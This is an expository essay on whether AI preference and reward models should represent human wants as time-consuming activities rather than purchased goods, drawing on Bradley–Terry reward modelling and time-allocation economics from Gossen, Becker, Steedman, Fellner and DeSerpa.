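# Should AI preference models treat human goods as time-consuming activities?

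## Two ways for an AI system to describe what people want

A preference model is the part of an AI system that estimates what a person wants and scores options by that estimate. Anyone who builds one has to decide what the options are. Economists usually describe wants as a ranking of things to have, with money limiting how many a person can get. A smaller tradition among economists describes wants as a ranking of things to do, with time as the limit. AI researchers took much of their mathematics of preference from economics, and it works with either description, so a designer can easily choose one without noticing.

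Several kinds of product use preference models. A recommender, the software that picks which posts, films or products a user sees, uses one to rank its candidates. In the feed code that the social network X released in January 2026, according to PPC Land, the model predicts how likely a user is to like, share, linger on or block each post. In chatbot training, a reward model learns from people's comparisons between pairs of answers, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A personal agent acts on its estimate of what the user wants. OpenAI's Dots, which the company opened to its $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Such an agent may have no separate preference model, because the estimate may be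 spread through a language model, but the estimate still determines which flight the agent books.

### From choices to scores

Reward models are the easiest of these to look inside, because their makers write down how a choice becomes a number. A rater sees two answers, i and j, and picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

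$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here r_i and r_j are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that the rater picks answer i. If the scores are equal, P is one half. If i leads by one point, P is about 73%, and if it leads by three points, P is about 95%. During training, the program scores both answers in each comparison and computes the probability of the rater's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.05 for a probability of 95% and about 3 for a probability of 5%. The program then adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty across all the comparisons.

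The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the result. A score of 4 has no meaning by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading raw scores as absolute utilities.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions the formula makes about people's preferences. Preferences are consistent, so someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A single number for each option captures them. Only the difference between two numbers matters, and each comparison is independent of the rest. Real raters often break these assumptions, but none of the four restricts what the options i and j can be. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*,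 the options were video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and a clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments. About an hour of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers later used the same formula to compare chatbot answers. It could also compare two objects, such as pianos, or two activities, such as ways of spending Tuesday evening.

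The drawback of this generality is that each comparison records which option won but not which features decided it, which *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats as a basic weakness of the method. If a buyer picks a digital piano over an upright, the reason may be that it was cheaper, or that headphones let the buyer play after the children are asleep, in the only free hour of the day. Both explanations fit the choice, but they predict different choices once the upright goes on sale. With enough comparisons, a model can tell such cases apart statistically, but only if the description of each option includes the feature that mattered, and product listings rarely include the buyer's schedule.

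### A piano bought and a piano played

The goods framing describes a person's wants as a ranking of bundles of goods, and prices and income determine which bundles the person can afford. The activity framing describes those wants as a ranking of ways to spend time, each of which may also use goods and attention.

Suppose someone buys a piano and plays it for three hours a week. In the goods framing, the entry is one piano, and the buyer gives up whatever else the money would have bought. In the activity framing, the entry is three hours of playing a week, with the piano as one of the things playing requires, and the player gives up the money and whatever else would have filled those hours. The economist Ian Steedman based his book *Consumption takes time* (2001) on the fact that every consumer has exactly 168 hours a week. Gary Becker's 1965 model, the best-known attempt to bring those hours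 into consumer theory, puts a money price on them.

The two descriptions differ on what could replace the piano. In the goods description, the near substitutes are other objects, such as a cheaper upright, a digital keyboard, or a sofa at the same price. In the activity description, they are other uses of three hours, such as singing in a choir, and free use of a piano in a church hall is nearly as good as owning one. The descriptions also differ on a piano that sits in the living room with its lid shut, because a goods model records the sale but not whether anyone plays the piano. Nisticò (2010), in *Production of (Pleasant) Time by Means of (Unpleasant) Time*, traces this omission to the assumption in standard consumer theory that buyers get satisfaction at the moment they get what they chose. That simplification does little harm for a loaf of bread, but for a piano bought to be played,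 it leaves out nearly everything the buyer was hoping for.

Activities require attention as well as time, and a person can run short of mental focus while still having time left. Nisticò imagines a Mrs Smith who enters a museum two and a half hours before she has to collect her children from basketball. After an hour of careful looking, her enjoyment gives way to physical and intellectual distress. She has ninety minutes left but cannot use them well on paintings. She might go to the shops across the street, or have a coffee in the museum's cafeteria and return to the paintings with new energy. Nisticò uses the case to illustrate diminishing returns, and boredom would produce the same drop in enjoyment, so it does not prove that attention is a separate resource. Still, Mrs Smith does not seem to be short of time, since spending ten minutes on coffee would make the remaining eighty worth having.

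Activities draw on the two resources in different proportions. The pianist can listen to the radio while cooking, because one of these activities needs little focus, but cannot learn a fugue while cooking. Three hours of practice on a Sunday morning and three hours spread over the ends of three working days count the same in a time budget, but may feel very different. An AI system with access to a calendar can find the free hours, but it has much less evidence about whether the person will be too tired to do anything demanding with them.

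Personal agents already handle tasks that involve goods, time and attention. OpenAI tests Dots on an evaluation named LifeVal, whose tasks, by Forlini's account, include ordering groceries, finding and booking classes, and unsubscribing from email lists. Groceries are goods. A class costs money but mostly takes time. Unsubscribing saves perhaps a minute a day and mainly spares the user's attention. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lean towards money. They include getting a better deal on an internet bill, requesting a refund when a television that the user has already bought drops by $300, and watching for apartments that match the user's "budget and preferences". An apartment that fits the budget may add an hour a day of travel, and whether the agent takes that hour into account depends on whether anyone included it in the preferences.

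### "What shall I do?"

Steedman's *What Shall I do?* (2007), a short paper for economists, makes the most direct argument for starting from activities. Its one stated purpose is to suggest that theorists of consumption might do well to concentrate on the use of time. Steedman argues that people ask "What shall I do?" more often than "What shall I buy?", and that it is the deeper question. A theory built on it connects more easily with philosophy, other social sciences and everyday common sense. Steedman mentions a still deeper question, "What ought I to be?", which people ask less often, but sets it aside as too difficult.

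In a passage of the 2001 book that Nisticò quotes, Steedman observes that many people wake up wondering how they will spend the day, and far fewer wondering what they must buy. That difference in frequency is hard to dispute, but it means little by itself, because a choice people rarely make can affect many of their days. People choose a home only a few times in a lifetime, and the choice settles their journey to work on thousands of mornings without anyone asking about it again.

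Depth matters more, because the answer to "What shall I do?" usually supplies the reason for a purchase. People buy a piano in order to play it. A purchase can also shape an activity. In another of Nisticò's examples, Mrs Smith buys a yearly pass to all the museums in town, and because she cannot get her money back, she has a strong incentive to keep going. But even this purchase is hard to explain without mentioning what she hopes to do with her Saturdays, which is roughly what Steedman's argument requires.

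The idea also predates the theory it is used to criticise. Hermann Heinrich Gossen, whose 1854 book economists generally regard as the origin of marginal utility, treated time as what people allocate. His laws describe how a pleasure fades as it continues and is weaker if repeated too soon. By Nisticò's account, Jevons, Menger and Walras then left time out by reducing the problem to an instantaneous choice between bundles of goods.

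Steedman was not writing about machines. A shopping assistant that waits for orders can leave the question "What shall I do?" to its user. But OpenAI describes Dots as finding ways to help before anyone asks. An agent like that has to guess what its user would want to be doing, whether or not its designers framed the problem that way.

### Prediction, a person's good, and advice

Someone who prefers the activity framing could be making any of three claims. The first is that it predicts choices better, so a model with data on people's free hours would more accurately predict who will buy a piano and who will sell it within two years. The second is that it better describes what is good for a person, because a piano is good for its owner when it is played, and an activity model counts the playing. The third is that it gives better recommendations, so people who follow its advice end up better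 off than people who follow a goods model's advice.

A model that predicts a person's choices well may still fail to describe what the person cares about. Its accuracy therefore does not show that it has identified what is good for them or that it can give them good advice. The belief that it does comes partly from the idea of revealed preference, a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses. This belief assumes that choices reveal what people want and that getting what they want is what is good for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome) explains this by rating apples above oranges. Another assigns the value one to exactly this sequence of purchases, which fits the data perfectly but does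 not explain what the person cares about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a case with more at stake, in which someone puts career before relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure.

Conversely, the activity framing can describe a good correctly but predict purchases poorly. Suppose that playing is what makes a piano good for its owner, and that many people buy pianos in the sincere but mistaken belief that they will play. A shop that wants to forecast sales should then model that belief and ignore the hours of playing.

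A correct account of someone's good does not guarantee good advice either. To use it, an agent needs to know how many free hours the person has and how tired they will be in them, and a bad guess about either can do more damage than a plain comparison of prices. In many cases the better account will not change the advice, since advice depends only on which option ranks first, and an agent may recommend the same piano under both framings. An agent might also improve its advice without a better model by asking "When would you play it?" before it places the order. Claims about prediction, a person's good, and advice therefore need separate evidence. Claims about prediction can be tested against people's choices. Claims about a person's good need some independent measure of how life goes, such as experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it. Claims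 about advice need a comparison of what happens to people who take it.

### The wider dispute over preferences

The question of whether to treat goods as activities is part of a larger argument about whether preferences adequately represent human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name "preferentist" for the view that they do, that rationality consists in satisfying them as far as possible, and that an AI system should therefore act to satisfy the preferences of the people it serves. Their central objection is that a preference ranks one option above another without including the reasons. People construct their preferences from reasons, and from concepts such as beauty or health that both describe and evaluate, so a model that keeps only the ranking has little basis for judging a new option. Some values also can't be measured on a common scale. A person who must choose between poverty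 in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent, and no single score can represent that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward models for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose aiming instead to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

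The view they criticize is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never define or describe values. The exact shares deserve some caution because the sample started from citations to four well-known papers, including the 2017 paper on video clips, and so favours work on learning from comparisons.

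The activity framing is a modest response to this criticism. It is still a ranking, and a system may still infer it from choices, so all the objections to rankings apply. Someone who has no settled preference between two countries will not acquire one because a model describes them as two ways of spending the week. The framing does change the content of the options. "Wants a piano" gives an agent an object to look for. "Wants to play the piano three evenings a week" also specifies what the object is for, which is at least part of the reason that a bare preference leaves out, and it gives the agent grounds for suggesting the church hall.

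## How time enters the price of everything

The piano in the church hall is free, but suppose it is half an hour's walk away. Three visits a week then require three hours of walking, and an agent comparing the hall with a digital piano rented for $40 a month has to weigh those hours against the money. In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), the economist Gary Becker worked out the standard method, which is to add the money value of the time an activity takes to its price.

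### Becker's model step by step

Becker starts from the traditional theory, in which a person buys quantities y_1 to y_n of n goods. Utility, a number for how well off the person is, depends directly on those quantities. The theory leaves out time, so the only limit is that total spending must equal income from work and other sources.

The first change concerns what utility depends on. In Becker's version, people combine goods with their own time to produce "commodities", a confusing name for what are mostly activities. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's time. Sleeping takes a bed, a house, time and (Becker adds, with a question mark) pills. If Z_i is the amount of activity i, x_i the goods that go into it and T_i the hours, then

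$$Z_i = f_i(x_i, T_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad U = U(Z_1, \ldots, Z_m)$$

The function f_i gives the amount of activity i that given amounts of goods and time will produce. U is utility, and m is the number of activities. Goods now affect utility only through the activities they make possible.

A person then faces two limits, one on money and one on time:

$$\sum_i p_i x_i = V + wT_w \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i T_i = T - T_w$$

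Here p_i is the price of the goods for activity i, V is income not from work, w is the hourly wage, T_w is hours worked, and T is the total number of hours, 168 in a week.

Hours of work appear in both equations, and Becker uses this to merge them. Someone who works an hour more has w more dollars and one hour less, so time turns into money at the wage. Replacing T_w in the money equation with T minus the hours spent on activities gives a single constraint:

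$$\sum_i p_i x_i + w\sum_i T_i = V + wT$$

The right-hand side is full income, the amount a person would have by working every available hour. The left-hand side divides it into spending on goods and the pay that the person gives up by not working. Someone who earns $15 an hour and has no other income has a full income of $2,520 for a 168-hour week. If this person works 40 hours, $600 is spent on goods and the other $1,920 is forgone pay. Nobody can work all 168 hours, and Nisticò (2014) explains in *Enjoyment Takes Time* that Becker's own definition of full income allows time for food and sleep, but only as much as keeps earnings at their highest.

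The last step is to find the price of a single activity. Suppose one unit of activity i, such as one film watched, always takes b_i units of goods and t_i hours. Its full price π_i is then

$$\pi_i = p_i b_i + w t_i$$

The person chooses as in the traditional theory, but using full prices instead of shop prices. If one activity has twice the full price of another, the person cuts back on it until a little more of it would add twice as much utility as a little more of the other. In the piano example, walking three hours a week takes about 13 hours a month, so ignoring any pleasure in the walk, the church hall is better than the $40 rental only for someone who values an hour at about $3 or less.

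*Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker* (Heckman, 2014) sets out some strong assumptions that the merger needs: an hour has the same price in every use, doubling both the goods and the time doubles the activity, and activities do not share their inputs. A pianist who listens to the radio while cooking violates the last assumption. Becker's general version drops the first. Evening and weekend hours are often cheaper because many firms are closed and the person could not have worked anyway. Becker cites a shipping line that advertised its five-day crossing to Europe as saving time for businessmen because it regularly included a weekend.

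### A film and a concert

Suppose a film costs $4 and takes two hours, and a concert costs $60 and takes three. The full price of each depends on what an hour is worth to the person going.

| Value of an hour | Full price of the film | Full price of the concert | Concert as a multiple of the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 | $60 | 15 |
| $15 | $34 | $105 | 3.1 |
| $60 | $124 | $240 | 1.9 |

The concert costs everyone 15 times as much money as the film. Its full price is about three times the film's for a user whose hour is worth $15, and less than twice the film's for a user whose hour is worth $60.

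Suppose that over a year the first user sees twelve films and goes to two concerts, while the second sees six films and goes to six concerts. The two may rank evenings out in exactly the same way and still choose differently, because the first gives up three films to go to a concert and the second gives up barely two. A goods model contains only the tickets, which cost both users the same, so its designer would have to attribute the difference to taste or income. The designer would conclude that the first user loves films and the second loves music, or that concerts are a luxury.

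This mistake matters most when circumstances change. A system that has labelled the first user a film lover will keep recommending films after their pay quadruples. Tastes are supposed to be the stable part of a preference model, but the taste inferred here partly reflects the user's wage.

Allowing for income does not remove the problem, because in Becker's model the source of income also matters. Suppose two people each have $1,200 a week, one from a well-paid job and the other from investments and a few hours of poorly paid work. If they have the same tastes, a goods model predicts that they will choose the same mix of films and concerts. Becker's model predicts that the investor will see more films, because the investor gives up less pay for each hour off work. Becker suggested testing this kind of prediction on household budget data.

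Responses to price cuts can mislead in the same way. If the ticket price of a concert halves to $30, the full price falls by 29% for the first user but by only 12.5% for the second. The second user, for whom even a free film takes $120 worth of time, will probably respond less and look like someone who doesn't care about prices.

Becker admitted that economists had done little systematic testing of the theory. One piece of evidence came from Margaret Reid's research on milk, which American households could carry home from a shop or have delivered. Families switched readily between the two when the price gap changed, and families with higher incomes bought relatively more delivered milk, as Becker would expect if their time was worth more. However, richer families might pay for delivery simply because they can afford it, so the income result is weak evidence about time. *Full price elasticities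 and the value of time* matches a French survey of family budgets with a survey of time use to calculate full prices. Its estimates of how strongly households respond to prices compare well with those from other methods, which is reassuring about the calculation but also suggests that adding time may not change forecasts of the average response very much. The film and concert example gives more reason to expect that adding time would improve predictions of how people differ, or of what one person does after changing jobs.

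### Gossen and Linder

More than a century before Becker, Gossen drew a curve showing how a pleasure fades. It looks like the modern textbook curve of diminishing utility, but its horizontal axis measures how long the pleasure lasts instead of the quantity of a good. Gossen also began his analysis without a budget constraint. Even if everything were free, people would still have to decide how to divide their days.

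The rule for dividing time among activities is to stop each one at the point where another minute of it would give the same pleasure as another minute of any other. Suppose someone has six free hours. Playing the piano gives 10 units of pleasure an hour at first, and this falls by 2 with each hour of playing. Reading starts at 7 and falls by 1. The best plan is three hours of each, because both then give 4 units an hour, and moving any time from one to the other would lower the total. Gossen wanted to apply this rule to a whole life, including pleasures that bring disproportionate deprivations later and refined pleasures that people can enjoy only after learning to appreciate them.

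In Gossen's theory, people experience pleasure during the time they spend consuming, whereas Becker's theory treats that time as a cost of producing something else. Nisticò objects that consumption time in Becker's theory "shows up only to disappear immediately", since utility comes once the production is over. Becker's full price therefore has no term for whether the person enjoys the time itself.

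The Swedish economist Staffan Linder used the cost of time to explain why people in rich countries feel rushed. His 1970 book, *The Harried Leisure Class*, starts from the fact that rising productivity brings more goods but no more hours. If an hour of work buys twice as much and free time stays the same, people have twice as many goods to fit into each free hour. They can consume faster, or they can replace slow pleasures with ones that take less time but cost more money. Godbey, in a review also titled *The Harried Leisure Class*, regards Linder as perhaps the first economist to understand and predict the frantic pace of modern leisure.

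Marginal Revolution's *The Harried Leisure Class* (2023), a blog post named after the book, applies the theory to differences between countries. Where time is worth less in money, meals and conversations last longer, and economic development brings fast food and even faster walking. Becker made a similar comparison in 1965, noting that Americans cook steaks and chops instead of stews. Americans were said to be more wasteful with goods and more frugal with time than people in poorer countries, and Becker thought both habits might be a sensible response to prices.

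When the value of an hour rises from $15 to $60, the film's full price rises by a factor of 3.6 and the concert's by only 2.3, so the film becomes more expensive relative to the concert, even though its ticket is cheaper. The economist William Baumol turned this into a general rule that, income effects aside, higher wages push people away from any activity that takes more time per dollar than the rest of what they do. But Atkinson and Stern (1979), in *A Note on the Allocation of Time*, showed that the rule holds for two activities and can fail for three. Their counterexample is a large, expensive meal followed by a long walk. The walk takes a lot of time and hardly any money, but if higher pay leads people to eat more such meals, they may take more of the walks too. An AI system that used Baumol's rule would therefore need to know which activities go together, which it couldn't learn from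 a list of hours and prices.

### Two constraints in place of one

Steedman, whose 2001 book is about the 168-hour week, objects to treating money and time as a single resource. Becker's merger works because people can always swap an hour for its wage. If a contract settles how many hours someone works, they have a sum of money M to spend and a separate stock of hours to fill:

$$\sum_i p_i b_i Z_i \le M \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i t_i Z_i = 168$$

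Work now counts as one of the activities, and its hours are already fixed. The two signs differ because money can be left over at the end of the week but hours can't, since even doing nothing all Sunday uses up the day's hours. As Nisticò observes, nobody can save or borrow time.

This undermines the standard assumption that more is better, meaning that people always prefer a bundle with more of one good and no less of any other. If everything takes time to consume and all 168 hours of the week are full, doing more of one activity means doing less of another, even if everything is free. People can own more, but the additional goods go unused unless their owner uses them faster or gives up something else. The Austrian economist Wolfgang Fellner, in *Von der Güter- zur Aktivitätenökonomie* (2012), asks what use a beach house is to someone who never finds the time to go there.

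According to Fellner, whether more is really better depends on which constraint a person runs into first. Suppose a user has 12 free hours a month for films and concerts and would ideally spend them on three films and two concerts, which cost $132 in total. With $100, the user has to replace some of the concert time with films, so more income would help. Fellner calls this relative money scarcity. With $132, the user can just afford the ideal month, and more income would change nothing. Fellner calls this relative satiation. With $200, the user has $68 left over, and more income would again change nothing. Fellner calls this relative time scarcity and says that a keen reader or hiker may experience it even on a fairly modest income.

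Consumer theory, which assumes that more is better, therefore applies only to people who are short of money. Fellner and Seidl (2012), in *The Relative Importance of Time and Money for Consumer Behavior and Prosperity*, add that only these people swap one activity for another when relative prices change.

Becker's approach and Steedman's lead to different forecasts if the user with $200 gets a pay rise but works the same hours. A system that follows Becker and prices the user's time at the wage treats each hour as more expensive, so the film loses some of its advantage and the system predicts more concerts. Steedman's two-constraint model predicts no change, because the user was already having their ideal month. A designer with records from before and after people's pay rises could check which forecast is more accurate.

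The strict two-constraint model has weaknesses of its own. The user can still save the $68 for retirement, give it away or spend it on better seats. Fellner and Seidl (2015), in *Satiated Consumers*, account for better seats by adding product quality to Steedman's model, and work out when people would still have had enough. The user can also pay someone to clean the flat, which turns money back into time at the cleaner's rate, whatever the user's own wage. Fellner and Seidl conclude that relative prices matter much less for behaviour than economists usually assume. How much less depends on how many people are short of time and how many are short of money, which a formal model cannot determine.

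### Is an hour worth the wage?

Steedman's distinction raises a practical problem for builders of preference models. To calculate the full price, they need the value of an hour as a resource, meaning how much one more free hour would be worth to the person in money. For many people, the wage is a poor estimate of this value, though it is an obvious candidate because a system may know it or be able to guess it from a job title.

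People who can't choose their hours may value another free hour at more or less than their wage. Suppose two nurses have the same pay and the same 36-hour contract. One would like to work 45 hours but can't get the shifts, so another free hour is worth less to them than the wage. The other would give up a day's pay to work 28, so another free hour is worth more. Becker's single constraint applies only to people already working the hours they would choose at their wage.

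Retired people, students, unpaid carers and the unemployed have no wage. Becker used the unemployed as evidence for the theory, since they lose less in earnings by giving up an hour and are more likely to go fishing, watch television or attend school. But a system that priced these groups' time at zero would be using the first row of the table, where the film costs $4 and the concert $60, and would unintentionally become a goods model again. It would also badly undervalue the time of a woman who looks after her disabled father and has one free evening a week.

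There are two usual ways to price the time of people who earn no wage. Jacob Mincer, Becker's colleague at Columbia, measured the cost of the time that children take by the wage their mother could have earned. That makes sense for someone who might take a job, but not for a man of 85. Nisticò finds that the calculation tends to be indeterminate for people who sell no labour, and suggests using the average wage in the economy. This produces a number, but one unrelated to how the particular person lives.

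Even among people with jobs, estimates of the value of time are usually below the wage. Becker valued commuters' time at about 40% of their average hourly earnings, using "many assumptions". He could not tell whether the estimate was so low because those assumptions were wrong or because people's choice of hours was severely limited. Atkinson and Stern report that studies of travel commonly find values below the wage before tax. Tax probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the French estimate is on average below even the after-tax wage.

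Atkinson and Stern suggest that many people value an hour at less than their wage because they dislike their work. Suppose someone earns $30 an hour and would pay $10 to be spared the unpleasantness of the last hour. If they had an extra hour in the day and worked it, they would gain $30 in pay but suffer $10 worth of unpleasantness, so the hour is worth $20 to them. For someone who enjoys their work, an hour is worth more than the wage. Studies also tend to find that the value of time is a smaller share of the wage for people on low pay. Atkinson and Stern think this may be because low-paid people dislike their work more, relative to what it pays, but they do not test this explanation.

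Becker's equations can still work if w stands for an estimate of what an hour is worth to the person rather than for the wage. If that estimate is 40% of the wage, an hour is worth $6 to the user who earns $15 and $24 to the user who earns $60. The concert then costs 4.9 times as much as the film for the first user and 2.5 times as much for the second, compared with 3.1 and 1.9 times at the full wage. The concert is still relatively more expensive for the lower-paid user, but the ratios have changed enough to alter many recommendations. An agent would do better to estimate w from its user's own decisions, such as whether they pay $40 more for a direct flight, than from their salary.

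### When one person's hour counts for more

Using a person's own value of time to advise that person is fairly harmless, but using such values to share out time among several people raises a question of fairness. Suppose a navigation service divides drivers between a fast road and a slow one to minimize the total cost of delay, and prices each driver's time at their wage. Ten minutes would cost $10 for a driver who earns $60 an hour, and so would forty minutes for a driver who earns $15 an hour. The service would therefore send the second driver on a detour of almost forty minutes to save the first driver ten.

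These dollar figures show what people would pay, which depends on how much money they have. If an extra dollar matters four times as much to the poorer driver, an hour adds equally to both drivers' well-being, and the difference in price reflects only the difference in their pay. The service misjudges the drivers' interests even though its arithmetic is correct.

Transport planners faced this problem long before it arose for AI systems. When a government decides whether to build a road, it counts the time that travellers would save. If it used each traveller's own value of time, it would tend to build roads where rich people drive, so some governments use a standard value for everyone. Britain, for example, does this for time outside work, while accepting that people's actual values differ. Drivyla, Fowkes and colleagues (2017) describe the work behind its more recent figures, in which researchers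 asked travellers what they were willing to pay to save time and used the answers to recommend national averages.

Britain still keeps information about how the value of time varies with income. According to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*, the main table in its data book gives values of time by mode of transport, purpose and distance, and separate tables give values by income band. The department uses the income tables to forecast who will take the train or pay a toll, and the main table to judge whether a project is worth its cost. An AI system could also use one set of values to predict behaviour and another to weigh people's interests, but only if its designers keep the two calculations separate. Even then, values that vary by mode and distance may still reflect income, if richer people take more of the long train journeys.

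A standard value can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a new road saves half an hour, has a $5 toll and replaces the old free road. At a standard value of $15 an hour, every driver is counted as gaining $7.50 worth of time, which is $2.50 more than the toll. But a driver who values an hour at $6 gains only $3 worth of time and ends up $2 worse off. When the same person pays the money and saves the time, the calculation should use that person's own value. The case for a common value is strongest where one person waits so that another doesn't have to.

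Becker pointed out that if a government caps the price of bread and people have to queue for it, the bread goes disproportionately to people who lose little income by waiting, including the poor and the unemployed. A personal agent that waits on hold with a clinic or in an online queue for tickets removes their advantage. If only well-paid users have such an agent, they will get the appointments.

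## Time that is enjoyed or endured, and what people want done for them

In Becker's simplest model, an hour on hold with a clinic and an hour at the piano have the same cost, which is the wage the person could have earned in that time. Yet most people would pay to avoid the hour on hold and would resent an agent that took over their piano playing. Becker treats hours as something people spend, like dollars, but unlike a dollar, an hour feels different depending on what it is spent on.

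Other economists soon began to correct this. *Beyond transport time* (Jara-Díaz and Rosales-Salas, 2017) traces the correction to Johnson, who in 1966 let hours of work and leisure affect utility directly. Oort did the same for travel in 1969, and DeSerpa extended the idea to every activity in 1971. Zeckhauser's essay *Time as the Ultimate Source of Utility* goes furthest. It argues, in what it admits is an extreme position, that how people use their time is the only ultimate source of utility. Zeckhauser complains that even Becker and Linder treat time mainly as a constraint. A preference model doesn't have to go that far. DeSerpa's version keeps goods as a source of utility alongside time, and it separates three values of an hour that are easy to confuse.

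### DeSerpa's three values of an hour

In DeSerpa's model, utility depends on the goods a person has and also on the hours they spend in each activity, including work:

$$U = U(x_1, \ldots, x_n,\; T_1, \ldots, T_n,\; T_w)$$

The person faces the same limits on money and time as in Becker's model. DeSerpa adds that using a good takes at least a certain amount of time. If each unit of good i needs at least a_i hours, then

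$$T_i \ge a_i x_i$$

A home-cooked dinner might need at least an hour in the kitchen. The cook can take longer than that but can't take less.

Now suppose the minimum for activity i falls by an hour, perhaps because of a better oven. The person gains a free hour to use as they like, and loses whatever they were getting out of the hour of cooking. Let μ be the utility of one more free hour, ∂U/∂T_i the utility of an hour of activity i in itself, and κ_i the net gain. Then κ_i = μ − ∂U/∂T_i. Dividing by λ, the utility of one more dollar, turns all of this into money:

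$$\frac{\kappa_i}{\lambda} = \frac{\mu}{\lambda} - \frac{\partial U/\partial T_i}{\lambda}$$

Jara-Díaz and Guevara (2003) set out this result and explain its terms in *Behind the Subjective Value of Travel Time Savings*. The left-hand side is the value of saving time in activity i. The first term on the right is the value of an hour as a resource, which is the same for every activity. The last term is the direct value of an hour in the activity, which is positive if the person likes it and negative if they dislike it. So the value of saving an hour equals its value as a resource minus its direct value. Strictly, these values apply to small changes, and they become less accurate as the change gets bigger.

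In Becker's simplest model, the direct value of time is zero in every activity, so saving an hour is always worth the wage. In DeSerpa's model, for someone who can choose their working hours, the value of an hour as a resource is the wage plus the direct value of an hour of work. The worker in the previous section disliked the job, so that direct value was negative and a free hour was worth less than the wage.

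People may pay to shorten even an activity they like. If a traveller values a free hour at $20 and the enjoyment of an hour on a scenic train at $15, they would pay up to $5 extra for a train that arrives an hour earlier. They may pay more than an hour's wage to avoid an hour of dull travel.

### Why a freely chosen hour is worth nothing to save

The formula gives a value of zero for saving an hour of piano playing, which looks wrong at first. But the player chooses to play three hours a week and can stop whenever another use of the time becomes more attractive. If a free hour were worth $20 and the last hour of playing had a direct value of $15, the player would play less. If the last hour had a direct value of $25, the player would play more and cut back on something else. The player therefore settles where the last hour's direct value is also $20, so saving an hour of playing is worth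 20 − 20 = 0.

The same holds for every activity on which people freely spend more than the minimum time, which is how DeSerpa defined leisure. By this definition, part of an activity can be leisure. In an example from Jara-Díaz and Rosales-Salas, someone could finish lunch in ten minutes but takes thirty. Lunch is necessary, but the extra twenty minutes are leisure, and a faster lunch would be worth nothing to this person.

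A value of zero here means the person's current use of the hour is already as good as any other. An AI system that read it as indifference to the activity could make a serious mistake, because the zero applies only to the last stretch. In the earlier example of someone with six free hours, the best plan was three hours of piano and three of reading, and moving five minutes from one to the other makes almost no difference. But if an agent sold the piano and filled the time with novels, the person would lose 21 units of pleasure from playing and gain only 7.5 from three more hours of reading, a net loss of 13.5. An agent can learn from small adjustments that a user doesn't mind playing a little less, and still know very little about how much they value playing.

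### How much of the cost of travel is dislike?

The separate parts of the formula are difficult to estimate, as research on travel shows. Jara-Díaz and Guevara studied 366 workers in Santiago, Chile, who in 1991 reported a simple working day of time at home, work, and the trips between them. From the workers' choices between car, bus, metro and other ways of travelling, the researchers estimated how much they would pay to save a minute of travel. They estimated the value of a free minute from the workers' hours of work and an assumed form for the utility function. For the middle-income group, saving a minute of travel was worth about 16 pesos. About 15 of those reflected dislike of the journey, and less than one reflected the value of the freed minute.

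A later estimate for the same city nearly reverses the proportions. According to Jara-Díaz's lecture slides *Beyond Transport Time*, saving an hour of travel in Santiago is worth $3.49, of which $2.75 is the value of the freed hour and $0.74 is dislike of traveling. In the German city of Karlsruhe, saving an hour is worth $38.50, of which dislike accounts for $27.50. These figures come from different samples and models, and Jara-Díaz and Guevara warned that their estimates depend on the assumption that the workers worked the hours they wanted. Dislike makes up anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of the total, so a designer shouldn't copy any of these splits into a product.

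An agent that books trains can often manage without the split, since a user's choices between fast and slow trains reveal the total. It needs the split if the user can pay for comfort as well as speed. Jokubauskaitė, who works with Austrian data, points out that the relative size of the two parts indicates which one transport investment should emphasise. An agent could use the same comparison to choose between a faster train and a quieter seat. It also needs the split to apply what it has learned about one activity to another. The value of a free hour applies to all the user's chores, but a dislike of crowded trains doesn't show whether they want someone else to cook.

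### When the price depends on the person's tastes

Juster, Courant and Dow (1981), in *A Theoretical Framework for the Measurement of Well-Being*, call the satisfactions that flow directly from activities "process benefits." The process benefit of cooking is the pleasure of doing it, as distinct from the pleasure of eating the dinner. An agent that orders an equally good dinner provides only the pleasure of eating it.

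Process benefits cause trouble for Becker's full price. If m is the value of an hour as a resource and v_i is the direct value of an hour in activity i, an extra unit of an activity that takes its minimum time costs

$$\pi_i = p_i b_i + (m - v_i)\,t_i$$

As before, p_i b_i is the money spent on goods and t_i is the time needed. Becker's version is the special case in which v_i is zero and m is the wage. The price now includes v_i, which reflects what the person likes.

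The economists Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter proved the general result in 1975. Market prices and the household's production methods fully determine an activity's price only if doubling all the inputs doubles the output and no input produces two things at once. Cooking breaks the second condition when the same hour produces both a dinner and enjoyment. The price of the dinner then also depends on the cook's tastes and on how much they have already cooked that week, since the fifth evening of cooking is probably less fun than the first.

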